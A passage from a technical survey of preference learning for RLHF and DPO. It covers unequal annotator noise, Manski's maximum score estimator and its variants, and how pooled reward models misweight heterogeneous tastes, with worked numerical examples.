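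The true rewards would have produced the same policy on the noisy prompt if β had been 4. Ignoring unequal noise therefore has the same effect as a heavier KL penalty on noisier prompts. This is a mistake if the prompt asks for a drug dose that annotators find hard to check, because the right answer matters no less when it is hard to check. It may be reasonable if the "noise" is sincere disagreement between annotators. Correcting for noise also magnifies sampling error. With 100 judgements of each pair, the fitted gaps have standard errors of about 0.31 on the first prompt and 0.21 on the second, and multiplying the second gap by 4 to recover the true reward gap raises its standard error to 0.83.

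Noise that varies only by prompt doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, provided the reward model can give each response any reward. Every reward gap for that prompt shrinks by the same factor, so picking the best of several responses gives the same result. But the factor differs between prompts, so comparing gaps across them would be misleading.

The damage is greater when the noise depends on how the two responses differ. Suppose including a source adds 1 to a response's utility and being correct adds 2, but annotators have to check facts when the responses differ in correctness, and this doubles the noise. If each comparison varies only one feature, annotators choose the better response 73 percent of the time for either feature, so the logit gives both a weight of 1. It predicts an even split between a correct answer without a source and a wrong answer with one, although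 annotators would choose the correct answer 62 percent of the time. If checking facts tripled the noise, the weight on correctness would fall to 0.67, and the reward model would score the wrong answer with a source higher.

Estimating a separate reward for each response offers less protection when the noise differs between pairs of responses to the same prompt. We then know only that the better response in each pair wins more than half the time, and Tang and colleagues found that win rates can mislead in this case.

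### How consistent are annotators?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that annotators gave when they rated the same or similar content more than once. The scores came from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and both use a scale from 0 to 100. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median annotator's rate was 56 percent in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms. In PRISM, the rate across all pairs is presumably so much lower than the median annotator's because annotators with many repeated pairs were more consistent. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

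In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. Simple random noise wouldn't explain this, because it would make annotators less predictable but not more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that adding parameters to the noise model isn't enough. They argue that developers should discard answers with no opinion behind them, but write a better question when an opinion shifts with the wording.

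Part of the correlation may come from the rating scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. General leniency would also cancel out if the same annotator compared two responses directly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Still, their repeated items provide evidence that ordinary preference data lack, because if an annotator changes their answer to an identical question, a stable taste for some unrecorded feature can't be the reason.

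### Adjusting for the annotator

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, bring Fiebig and colleagues' scale model to reward learning. An annotator with recorded characteristics x prefers y to y′ with probability

σ( s(x) · (r(y) − r(y′)) )

A larger s means less noise, and a negative s describes someone who tends to choose the worse response. Doubling s and halving every reward would leave the choice probabilities unchanged, so Liu, Lu and Sun fix one part of s in advance and learn the rest. The loss is convex in the reward weights for a given s, and convex in the parameters of s for given rewards, but not in both together. Their algorithm therefore alternates gradient steps between the two. They prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the true values.

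The method also gives a confidence interval for each reward. A developer picking the best of several responses can choose the one whose interval has the highest lower limit, which avoids responses that score well only because their reward estimates are imprecise.

The annotator's scale matters less when developers assign annotators to prompts at random, because the noise is then unrelated to the features and ignoring it mostly rescales the rewards. In that case, modelling the noise mainly improves precision by giving reliable annotators more weight. This weighting requires characteristics that predict reliability, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency.

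Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses each annotator's own past ratings instead. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a line for each annotator, with a slope and an offset, to convert rewards into that person's 0–100 scores. An annotator with few ratings gives an unreliable line, so the method shrinks it towards the average line. The annotator's own slope gets the weight

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of true slopes between annotators and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. If V is three times τ², the annotator's own slope counts for a quarter and the average slope for three quarters.

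For 1,394 PRISM annotators, this reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores by 8.58 percent, from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.3. The share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.3 percent because a line with a positive slope preserves the order. Raj also found that most of the improvement comes from the offsets and appears even with shuffled rewards. Offsets cancel when one person compares two responses, so only the smaller improvement from the slopes is relevant to noise in comparisons.

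### Adjusting for the prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own scale in DPO:

loss = −log σ( (β · A − m) / q(x) )

Here A is the amount by which the policy's log probability ratio favours the preferred response, as in DPO. The margin m is larger when the annotator reported a stronger preference, and q(x) is the prompt's scale. With m = 0 and q = 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

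Known margins sometimes let us separate the reward gap from the scale, which we cannot do from choices alone. For three responses to one prompt, say we know the value of (gap − m)/q for the comparisons 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3, where m is the margin and q is the scale. If we add the first two values and subtract the third, the reward gaps cancel, because the gap between 1 and 3 is the sum of the other two. If all three margins are 1, the result is −1/q, which gives the scale. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they cancel too, and the scale remains unknown. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the scale is identified unless we can assign a number to each response so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared.

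Such numbers always exist for a single pair of responses, and most of their training prompts have only one pair. The values of (gap − m)/q also can't be determined from the data, so the theorem can't justify estimating a separate scale for each prompt. In practice, they train five preliminary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure how well each one predicts the margins on the remaining fifth. They then train a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt.

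Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that this scale equals the annotators' noise, since it may also reflect errors in the preliminary policies. They also prove that a prompt can receive a larger scale just because its responses vary more in length, so their full method divides each response's log probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences and had a separate reward model judge its answers against those of ordinary DPO:

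| Training method | Win rate against DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate against DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and prompt scale | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length normalisation | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins, length normalisation and prompt scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Margins and length normalisation account for much of the improvement. The prompt scale adds 6 to 9 percentage points when combined with length normalisation but only about 1 point without it, perhaps because without normalisation the scale partly reflects response length. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the full method beat the version without a prompt scale 57.7 percent of the time. The 800 prompts are the fairer test, because Khorasani and colleagues selected the full method using the other 400. All these results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the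 win rates would vary if training were repeated.

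## Maximum score: using only which option is chosen more often

Correcting for unequal noise usually requires a model of how the noise varies with the annotator, the prompt or some recorded variable, but maximum score estimation does not need one. Manski proposed the estimator in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (1975) and gave the first complete proof that it is consistent in *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985).

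### The median assumption

A person picks the first of two options when θ · z + e is positive, where z is again the difference in features, θ the true weights and e the error difference. Manski assumes that e has a median of zero at every value of z, so that it is as likely to be negative as positive. Then

P(first option chosen) > ½ exactly when θ · z > 0

The errors can otherwise have any distribution, and their spread can depend on the features in any way. The assumption is natural when the errors of two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, because their difference is then symmetric around zero. It can fail when people's tastes differ, because the error then includes each person's departure from the typical weights. A different sign-based estimator exists for that case.

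To estimate the weights, we try candidate weights b and predict that everybody chooses the option with the higher index. The score is the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones:

S(b) = (1/n) Σ (2y_i − 1) · sgn(b · z_i)

Here y_i is 1 if person i chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The estimate is the b with the highest score.

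Suppose a share P of the people who face z choose the first option. Predicting the majority choice is right more often than predicting the minority choice, by |2P − 1|. The true weights predict the majority choice at every z, so in a large sample no other weights predict more choices correctly.

The annotators in the earlier example value a source at 1 and a correct answer at 2, but their errors are three times as spread out when they have to check facts. They prefer a response with a source to one without 73 percent of the time, and a correct response to an incorrect one 66 percent of the time. When the two features conflict, they prefer the correct answer without a source 58 percent of the time. If conflicts make up less than about 17 percent of comparisons and the rest divide equally between the other two kinds, a logit gives the source more weight than correctness. Given enough data,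 maximum score gets the order right however rare the conflicts are, because only weights that put correctness above the source predict all three majorities.

### A count by hand

For each of the six trips that illustrated Cosslett's and Han's methods, the prediction switches from bus to car when the value of time rises above the extra cost of driving divided by the minutes saved. This threshold is 50 cents a minute for trip A, 25 for B, 30 for C, 20 for D, 13.3 for E and 12.5 for F. The commuters drove on trips B, E and F and took the bus on the others.

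| Value of a minute | Correct predictions | Number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 cents | A, C, D | 3 |
| 12.5 to 13.3 cents | A, C, D, F | 4 |
| 13.3 to 20 cents | A, C, D, E, F | 5 |
| 20 to 25 cents | A, C, E, F | 4 |
| 25 to 30 cents | A, B, C, E, F | 5 |
| 30 to 50 cents | A, B, E, F | 4 |
| Above 50 cents | B, E, F | 3 |

Two separate ranges of values tie for the best score. Han's method, which compares the trips with one another, gave its best score to every value above 20 cents. Maximum score compares each trip's index only with zero, so it uses less of the information in the data.

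Like Han's count, the score has no slope to follow, but sorting the switching points quickly finds the best value along any one line. Manski and Thompson (1985) use this in the algorithm they describe in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*. The algorithm finds the best point in one direction, searches a perpendicular direction from there, and continues until no direction improves the score. It then tries random directions in case the score is higher elsewhere.

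Rosen and Ura (2020) show in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* that maximum score is also a form of maximum likelihood. If we know only the median of the errors, the best-fitting error distribution gives probability 1 to every choice that the weights predict correctly and probability ½ to every other choice, which is the most that the median assumption allows. The likelihood is then ½ raised to the number of wrong predictions.

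### When signs determine the weights

Doubling all the weights doesn't change any signs, so maximum score can recover the weights only up to scale. Manski showed that it can do this if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others and at least one feature can take any real value, whatever the values of the rest.

The comparisons with θ · z = 0 form a flat boundary in the space of features, where the majority choice switches from one option to the other. Finding this boundary gives the direction of θ. Comparisons close to the boundary are the most useful for locating it, and we learn little about trade-offs from those far away. Manski and Thompson measured this effect in simulations with two weights, an intercept and a slope, whose direction is a single angle. With constant noise and 200 observations, the root mean square error of the angle was 11 degrees when the feature was centred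 on the boundary and 21 degrees when about 97.5 percent of observations lay on one side.

### Accuracy compared with the logit

Manski's 1975 paper covered choices among several options and included a simulation with five options, four unknown weights and 400 observations. According to Amemiya's *Advanced Econometrics*, maximum score had very little bias, but its root mean square error was about twice that of the logit. A logit would need only about 100 observations to be as accurate as maximum score was with 400. But the simulated choices followed a logit, so the comparison favoured the logit as much as possible.

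Manski and Thompson later tried other error distributions, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each. With 200 observations and a standard normal feature, the root mean square errors were:

| Noise | Maximum score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Grows exponentially with the feature | 3° | 6° |
| Proportional to the size of the index | 3° | 11° |
| Shrinks away from the boundary | 14° | 5° |
| Constant, logistic | 13° | 8° |
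| Constant, heavy-tailed | 10° | 6° |
| Constant, uniform | 18° | 11° |

The logit did better in all three cases with constant noise, although the errors were logistic in only one of them. It also did better when the noise was mildly unequal. Maximum score did better when the noise was strongly unequal. When the noise grew exponentially with the feature and the feature was centred at 1 instead of 0, the logit converged to a slope with the wrong sign. People with high values of the feature chose almost at random, so the share choosing the first option fell as the feature rose. The error was 52 degrees for the logit and 24 for maximum score.

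Manski and Thompson recommend maximum score as a check on the logit when a researcher is unsure whether the noise is constant. Ota and Otsu turn this check into a formal test in *Specification Testing for Binary Choice Model via Maximum Score*. The test rejects a probit or logit if its estimate is too far from the maximum score estimate. In simulations with 10,000 observations, it rejected a probit in 79 to 100 percent of runs when the noise was unequal, depending on how the feature was distributed, but in only 14 to 28 percent when the noise was logistic. With 500 observations and a standard normal feature, it detected unequal noise in about 21 percent of runs. These figures use critical values that a researcher would have to estimate in practice, and estimating them mostly lowers the test's power.

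### Cube-root convergence

Maximum score is imprecise because few observations help locate the boundary. A candidate direction that is wrong by a small angle δ mispredicts the majority choice only in a thin wedge around the boundary, which contains a share of the data proportional to δ. Choice probabilities in the wedge are within about δ of one half, so the mistake lowers the expected score by about δ². Random variation in the score over the wedge is about √(δ/n). The data can rule out the wrong direction only if δ² is larger than √(δ/n), which requires δ to be larger than about n^(−1/3).

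Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, versus four times for a logit. Kim and Pollard proved this cube-root rate in 1990 and derived the large-sample distribution of the estimate, which isn't normal. Manski and Thompson had already seen signs of the rate. In four of their six cases, the standard deviation shrank at rates between n^(−0.36) and n^(−0.40). When noise was proportional to the index, the standard deviation shrank at about n^(−1), because the choice probability then jumps at the boundary. A small direction error δ then lowers the expected score by about δ instead of δ², and the same calculation gives δ of about 1/n.

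Gary Chamberlain showed in 1984 that, under Manski's assumptions, no regular estimator converges at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), so a better way of counting would not restore that rate. An estimator is regular, roughly, if its large-sample behaviour is stable under small changes in the true distribution.

Stronger assumptions bring the rate closer to the usual one. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced the step in the score with a smooth curve, so that the weights maximise

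Σ (2y_i − 1) · K(b · z_i / h)

where K rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and the bandwidth h shrinks as the data grow. If the error distribution has s derivatives, the estimator can reach the rate n^(−s/(2s+1)). With s = 2, halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data, and with s = 4 it takes 4.8 times. The estimate is also normally distributed in large samples, so standard methods of inference apply. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018), in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, warn that smoothing introduces bias, and that the usual corrections for this bias work poorly when the noise is unequal, the very situation in which a researcher would want maximum score.

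### Confidence intervals without the ordinary bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap measures uncertainty by re-estimating the weights on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. In Manski and Thompson's simulations, it gave about the right root mean square error on average for three of the four noise patterns. But Abrevaya and Huang proved in 2005 that it is inconsistent for maximum score. The distribution of the estimate depends on how features and choices behave at the boundary, where resampling only repeats the same few observations.

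Drawing smaller samples solves the problem in theory, but the results depend heavily on their size, and there is no good rule for choosing it. Patra and colleagues instead estimate smooth curves for the distribution of the features and for the choice probabilities, and draw new datasets from them. They prove that this bootstrap is consistent, and it outperformed the alternatives in their simulations.

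Rosen and Ura avoid large-sample approximations. To test candidate weights b, they compare them with rival weights v, using only the people for whom b and v predict different choices. If b is right, each of these people chooses as b predicts with probability at least one half, so the worst case is a series of fair coin flips. Suppose only 40 out of 100 such people choose as b predicts. Fair coins would give 40 or fewer heads less than 3 percent of the time, so this result is evidence against b. The full test takes the largest discrepancy over many rivals and simulates coin flips to find how large it could be by chance.

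The candidates that pass form a confidence set with guaranteed coverage at any sample size, even if no feature is continuous. Rosen and Ura illustrate the method with a standard dataset on how people choose to travel, taken from a 1993 study by Joel Horowitz.

### When every feature is discrete

Transport surveys often offer everyone the same few trips. Suppose a survey offers two. On the first, driving saves 10 minutes and costs an extra $5, and most people take the bus, so a minute is worth less than 50 cents. On the second, driving saves 20 minutes and costs an extra $4, and most people drive, so a minute is worth more than 20 cents. Surveying more people would make us more certain which option the majority chooses on each trip, but it would not narrow the range of 20 to 50 cents.

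For this problem, Komarova (2013) uses the inequalities that the majorities imply to bound the weights. The range stays wide, but its endpoints are easy to estimate. Blevins (2015) shows that a set estimator similar to maximum score converges arbitrarily fast when all features are discrete. With a continuous feature of limited range, the rate is close to the cube root of the sample size.

Exact ties cause a different problem. Suppose the survey adds a trip that saves 10 minutes for $3, and the population splits evenly on it. If the median of the errors is unique, an even split means the two options are equally good, so a minute is worth exactly 30 cents. Maximum score can't use this information, because both predictions are right equally often. In any actual sample, one side will be ahead by chance. If the drivers are ahead, the estimate is 30 to 50 cents, and if the bus riders are ahead,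 it is 20 to 30 cents. Surveying more people doesn't make the estimate settle on either range.

In *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2022, revised November 2026), Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov use this randomness to recover the lost information. In the example, 30 cents belongs to both possible ranges, and every other value belongs to at most one. They prove that, in large samples, the estimated range includes each value compatible with the model (or on the edge of that set) with probability one, and any other value with probability at most one half. Their estimator keeps the values whose probability of being included is above a cutoff between one half and one. Since one sample gives only one range, the researcher has to approximate these probabilities.

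Exact ties can matter in practice. Khan and colleagues point out that evenly split groups of voters can decide a close election. Near-ties also cause trouble in small samples. If 51 percent of commuters drive and the rest take the bus, bus riders will outnumber drivers in about 38 percent of samples of 100. In an application to the 2019 UK general election, the new estimator restricted the weights in ways that maximum score did not.

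### Pairwise accuracy and the DPO loss

A common test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. Accuracy equals (1 + S)/2, where S is Manski's score with the reward gap in place of b · z. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest accuracy is therefore doing maximum score estimation.

Accuracy changes in steps, so developers train on a smoother loss. Let s be the amount by which the implicit reward in direct preference optimization (DPO) favours the response that the annotator preferred. The loss that corresponds to accuracy is 1 when s is negative and 0 when it is positive. Kallus notes that replacing this loss with the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−s)) gives the DPO objective.

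If the model can express a reward function that predicts every majority choice, then with enough data the reward function that predicts the most individual choices correctly will also predict every majority. Minimizing the DPO loss does the same if the model can reproduce every choice probability. But when some comparisons are noisier than others, even a model that can give any response any reward may be unable to do this, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Minimizing the DPO loss can then get some majorities wrong. For the annotators who find facts hard to check, suppose that a tenth of comparisons are between a correct answer without a source and a wrong answer with one. The logit's weights prefer the wrong answer in all of these comparisons, yet they predict 66.8 percent of choices correctly overall, less than two points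 below the 68.5 percent for the true weights. Even the true weights fall far short of 100 percent because the annotators are noisy.

Horowitz's smooth score would stay closer to accuracy than the logistic loss does, because its penalty for badly wrong predictions levels off while the logistic penalty keeps growing. Kallus suggests that developers could train a language model on the smooth score with ordinary gradient steps, but did not test this and warns that the objective may have a very rough surface.

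### The same signs can produce different policies

For a linear utility with rich enough features, the signs of all the utility differences determine the weights up to scale. They determine much less about a flexible reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true rewards of 2 for A, 1.9 for B and 0 for C. A reward model that assigns them 2, 0.1 and 0 gets every sign right, so it has the same accuracy as the true reward on any set of comparisons between them. Any increasing transformation of the rewards for a prompt leaves the signs unchanged. A linear model rules out most such transformations because the result would no longer be linear in the features. Kallus concludes that signs generally can't identify anything much more complex than a linear index, even up to scale.

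The sizes of the gaps matter once the developer trains a policy with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and the developer adjusts β so that both reward functions lead to a KL divergence of 0.42:

| Rewards for A, B and C | β | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, 0 (true) | 0.29 | 58.6%, 41.3%, 0.05% | 1.96 |
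| 2, 0.1, 0 | 1 | 77.8%, 11.6%, 10.5% | 1.78 |

If A and B are both helpful and C is dangerous, the second policy gives C nearly 200 times as often as the first. No other value of β would fix this, because the second reward function gives B almost as low a reward as C. Kallus still sees value in a policy trained on signs, since it is the best policy for some reward function that ranks responses in the same order as the true one.

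DPO infers the sizes of the gaps from how lopsided the choices are, but under the median assumption alone, a narrow majority could come from a small gap or from a large gap with a lot of noise. Kallus's learners drop the logistic link but keep a common error distribution, which lets them recover the relative sizes of the gaps. If a developer can't assume even a common error distribution, comparisons can show which responses are better but not how far the policy should shift towards them. Determining how far would take further evidence, such as annotators' reports of how strongly they prefer one response.

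## What one utility function estimates when people differ

The logit, the semiparametric estimators and maximum score each fit one utility function to everybody's choices, which economists call a pooled model. If people's tastes differ in ways the data do not record (unobserved heterogeneity), the differences become part of the error. A pooled model can still predict how many people will choose an option, but it estimates much less reliably how much people gain from that option. A developer who trains a language model on the fitted utilities relies on those estimates of gain.

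### Smaller coefficients, correct average effects

Suppose commuters agree on the value of time and money but differ in how much they enjoy driving. A commuter drives when θ · z + v + e is positive, where v is the unrecorded enjoyment and e is a normal error with a variance of 1. If v is also normal, with mean zero and variance τ², and is unrelated to the features z, then v + e is normal with variance 1 + τ². The share of commuters who drive is therefore

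P(car) = Φ(λ · θ · z), where λ = 1/√(1 + τ²)

The estimates from a probit that leaves out v approach λθ instead of θ. With τ² = 1, every weight shrinks to 0.71 of its true value. Yatchew and Griliches (1985) derived the factor λ. The ratios between the weights stay correct, and so does the value of an hour. In a linear regression, by contrast, leaving out a feature unrelated to the others doesn't bias their coefficients.

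Jeffrey Wooldridge showed in a 2002 textbook that the shrinkage does no harm to the average partial effect. For a commuter with enjoyment v, a small increase in feature k raises the chance of driving by θ_k · φ(θ · z + v) per unit. To average this over all commuters, we can average the probabilities first and differentiate afterwards:

average over v of θ_k · φ(θ · z + v) = derivative of Φ(λ · θ · z) = λθ_k · φ(λ · θ · z)

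The right-hand side is exactly what the pooled probit estimates. With τ² = 1 and θ · z = 2, the effect is 0.05θ_k for a commuter with average enjoyment and 0.10θ_k when averaged over all commuters. The pooled probit gives 0.10θ_k, which is the correct population average but about twice the effect for the commuter with average enjoyment.

The logit has no such neat formula, so Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, turned to simulation. Choices depended on two independent features, each with a weight of 1, and on a logistic error, all with the same variance. Cramer fitted a logit with both features and then left one out, trying several distributions for the omitted feature. In a separate set of simulations, the logit kept both features but the errors had the wrong distribution. Each figure is an average over 100 samples of 3,000 choices:

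| Distribution of the omitted feature or of the errors | Weight after omitting a feature | Average effect after omission, relative to the full model | Weight when the errors have this distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.680 | 0.999 | 1.005 |
| Normal | 0.664 | 1.001 | 0.956 |
| Heavy-tailed (t with 6 degrees of freedom) | 0.687 | 0.999 | 1.028 |
| Lognormal | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.036 |
| Two values, split 50/50 | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.835 |
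| Two values, split 20/80 | 0.677 | 0.996 | 1.005 |

The formula for λ predicts a weight of 0.71 after the omission, and most of the results are close to that value. The average effect barely changes. A wrong error distribution changes the weight by less than 5 percent, except when the errors take only two equally likely values.

The average effect is stable because of how the logit fits the data. At the best fit, the prediction errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. When the features are jointly normal, the covariance between the features and any smooth function of them determines that function's average slope (Stein's lemma). The fitted curve must therefore have the same average slope as the true choice share, whatever the distribution of the errors in utility. When those errors take only two values, the estimated and true average effects are both 0.121. Cramer thought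 the estimate had a small bias because it was 0.128 with logistic errors.

The probit weights its prediction errors differently and lacks this guarantee. Wooldridge's result requires v to be normally distributed. In a later simulation study, *Is neglected heterogeneity really an issue in binary and fractional regression models?*, independent heterogeneity did not bias the logit's average effects but could bias the probit's.

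### When tastes and features are related

These results hold only if the heterogeneity is independent of the features. Suppose a minute is worth 0.03 to every commuter, but those who would save 40 minutes by driving also enjoy it (v = 0.5), and those who would save 10 minutes dislike it (v = −0.5). With normal errors, 96 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second drive. A probit with a constant attributes the whole difference to time and estimates the value of a minute at 0.063, more than double the true value, so the average effect of a minute is now wrong as well.

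Randomly assigning annotators to prompts prevents this. On Chatbot Arena, for example, users instead write their own prompts and judge the answers, so people who ask for code may have different tastes from people who ask for poems.

Repeated choices by the same person can identify the common coefficients and still leave the average partial effects undetermined, if each person's v can be related to the features in any way. Liu, Poirier and Shiu (2025) explain this in *Identification and estimation of partial effects in nonlinear semiparametric panel models* and give conditions under which both are identified.

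Even with random assignment, the weights shrink equally only if people differ in v alone. If they also differ in the weights, the spread of the error depends on the features, which has the consequences described for unequal noise. Suppose every annotator values a source at 1, while the value of a correct answer is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. When the responses differ in one feature at a time, 84 percent of annotators prefer the response with a source, but only 81 percent prefer the correct response, because some care little about correctness. A pooled probit gives correctness a weight of 0.89 and a source a weight of 1.

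These shares are accurate, and they are all a transport planner needs to decide how many buses to run. But a share counts each person once, no matter how much the choice matters to them.

### A narrow majority for the worse option

An example from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, shows how far the two can diverge. Compared with an alternative worth zero, an option gives 70 percent of people a gain of 1 and the other 30 percent a loss of 3. Average utility is 0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 3 = −0.2, so people are worse off on average. If each person chooses according to a logit, the share who pick the option is

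0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−3) = 0.7 · 0.731 + 0.3 · 0.047 = 0.526

Because 53 percent of people choose the harmful option, the pooled logit gives it a utility of log(0.526/0.474) = 0.10 and ranks it first. If the people who lose 3 lost 30 instead, average utility would be −8.3, but 51 percent would still choose the option. People who lose 3 already reject it 95 percent of the time, so a larger loss can barely change their choices.

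The same thing happens to the weights on features. For independent standard normal features, Aouad and colleagues' analysis gives

pooled weights ∝ average over people of a_i · θ_i, where a_i = average over z of σ′(θ_i · z)

Here θ_i is person i's own weights, and a_i is how strongly that person's choice probability responds to a small change in utility. The pooled estimate is a weighted average of people's tastes. Strong preferences move choice probabilities toward 0 or 1, where the logistic curve is flat, which makes a_i small. For someone whose weights have length 1, a_i is 0.207, and for someone whose weights have length 3, it is 0.115. The second person therefore has about 1.7 times as much influence on the estimate as the first, compared with 3 times in a plain average.

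If everybody's a_i were the same, pooling would only rescale the weights, and a developer could offset that by adjusting β. When the a_i differ, the pooled weights are generally also wrong relative to one another. In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, restated for text, half of all annotators give correctness a weight of 2 and length a weight of −1, and the other half ignore correctness and give length a weight of 1. The average annotator is therefore indifferent to length. But the annotators who like long answers have weaker preferences overall, so each unit of their utility counts for more, and the pooled model gives length a positive weight, 0.23 times the weight on correctness. A policy trained on this reward would write longer answers.

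### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose choosing the weights that correctly predict the most individual choices, which is known as the maximum score criterion. Their contribution is a condition under which this criterion finds the average of people's tastes.

The condition is symmetry. Let θ̄ be the average weights. For every departure ε from the average, people with weights θ̄ + ε must be as common as people with weights θ̄ − ε. To see why this is enough, take a comparison in which the first option is better on average, so that m = θ̄ · z is positive, and match each person with their mirror image. If one has a utility difference of m + d, the other has m − d. Their probabilities of choosing the first option add up to

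σ(m + d) + σ(m − d) = 1 + σ(m + d) − σ(d − m)

which is more than 1, because m + d is larger than d − m. Every matched pair therefore favours the first option on balance, and so does the population. The majority choice always has the sign of the average utility, and with enough data and enough variation in the features, only the direction of θ̄ predicts every majority. The annotators who disagree about length satisfy the condition. When two responses differ only in length, they split evenly, and the sign estimator correctly gives length no weight.

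The logistic loss lacks this property because a single set of weights can't fit the choice probabilities when tastes differ. Aouad and colleagues smooth the step in the count, as Horowitz does, and make the smoothed curve steeper during training.

They prove that the angle between the estimate and θ̄ shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, provided the features vary continuously around zero and enough people have tastes near the average. This is slow, but the exponent doesn't depend on the number of features. Methods that estimate the whole distribution of tastes without assuming its shape typically converge more slowly with each added feature.

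In their main experiment, the annotators were 200 "digital twins", language-model personas that each imitate a real person who had answered about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, playing each persona, gave its probability of preferring one response to the other for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted each persona's weights on 2,880 features and treated the average of those weights as the truth. With 200,000 simulated choices, the pooled logit's estimate was 63 degrees from the true average, and the sign estimator's was 41 degrees from it. The pooled logit disagreed with the true average about which response was better on roughly 12 percent of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8 percent. When the researchers multiplied the variance of tastes by 12, these rates rose to 18 and 11 percent.

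An angle of 41 degrees would imply disagreement on 23 percent of pairs if responses differed equally in all directions. The actual disagreement is lower, so much of the error must lie in directions in which real responses seldom differ. Nobody forced the personas' tastes to be symmetric, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the method works when its assumptions hold only roughly. But it relies on GPT-4o-mini's probabilities to measure how much people care. The published version also reports better predictions than the standard method on real human feedback, but those data don't contain anyone's true utility.

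Symmetry fails in the example of the narrow majority, where 70 percent of people have a utility of 1 and 30 percent have −3. Most people gain, but average utility is −0.2. Because 53 percent choose the harmful option, the sign estimator ranks it first, just as the pooled logit does. If half of all people had gained 1 and half had lost 1.4, average utility would again have been −0.2, but only 46 percent would have chosen the option and both methods would have been right. The sign estimator corrects the distortion in how different people's weights combine, but it can't detect a minority with much more at stake than the majority, which is the case that worries people most.

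### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

No other method could do better with the same data, because a population in which everybody gained 0.10 would also produce the 53 percent, and for that population the option really would be better. Even unlimited anonymous choices can't distinguish the two populations.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought this problem to preference training in 2023, in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity. When annotators see all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their win rates, so pooling people amounts to a Borda count, an election in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

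Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The poorer students need that information badly. The Borda count ranks answers without it higher, although including it would raise average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, a pooled model ranks responses in the order of their average utilities if each person's departure from the average is an independent draw from the same distribution for every response. Disagreement about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition, because people differ far more about that response than about others. They also prove that no procedure that learns from anonymous comparisons can always recover this order. A pooled logit can get the order wrong even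 when the majority favours the response with the higher average utility in every pair, so that following the majorities would get it right.

They tested pooling with a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, the harmful one elicited by a jailbreak prompt. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful response in 4 percent of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness in 52 percent, and one trained on both in 25 percent. Their own method estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of one number. Scoring responses by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the pooled model's.

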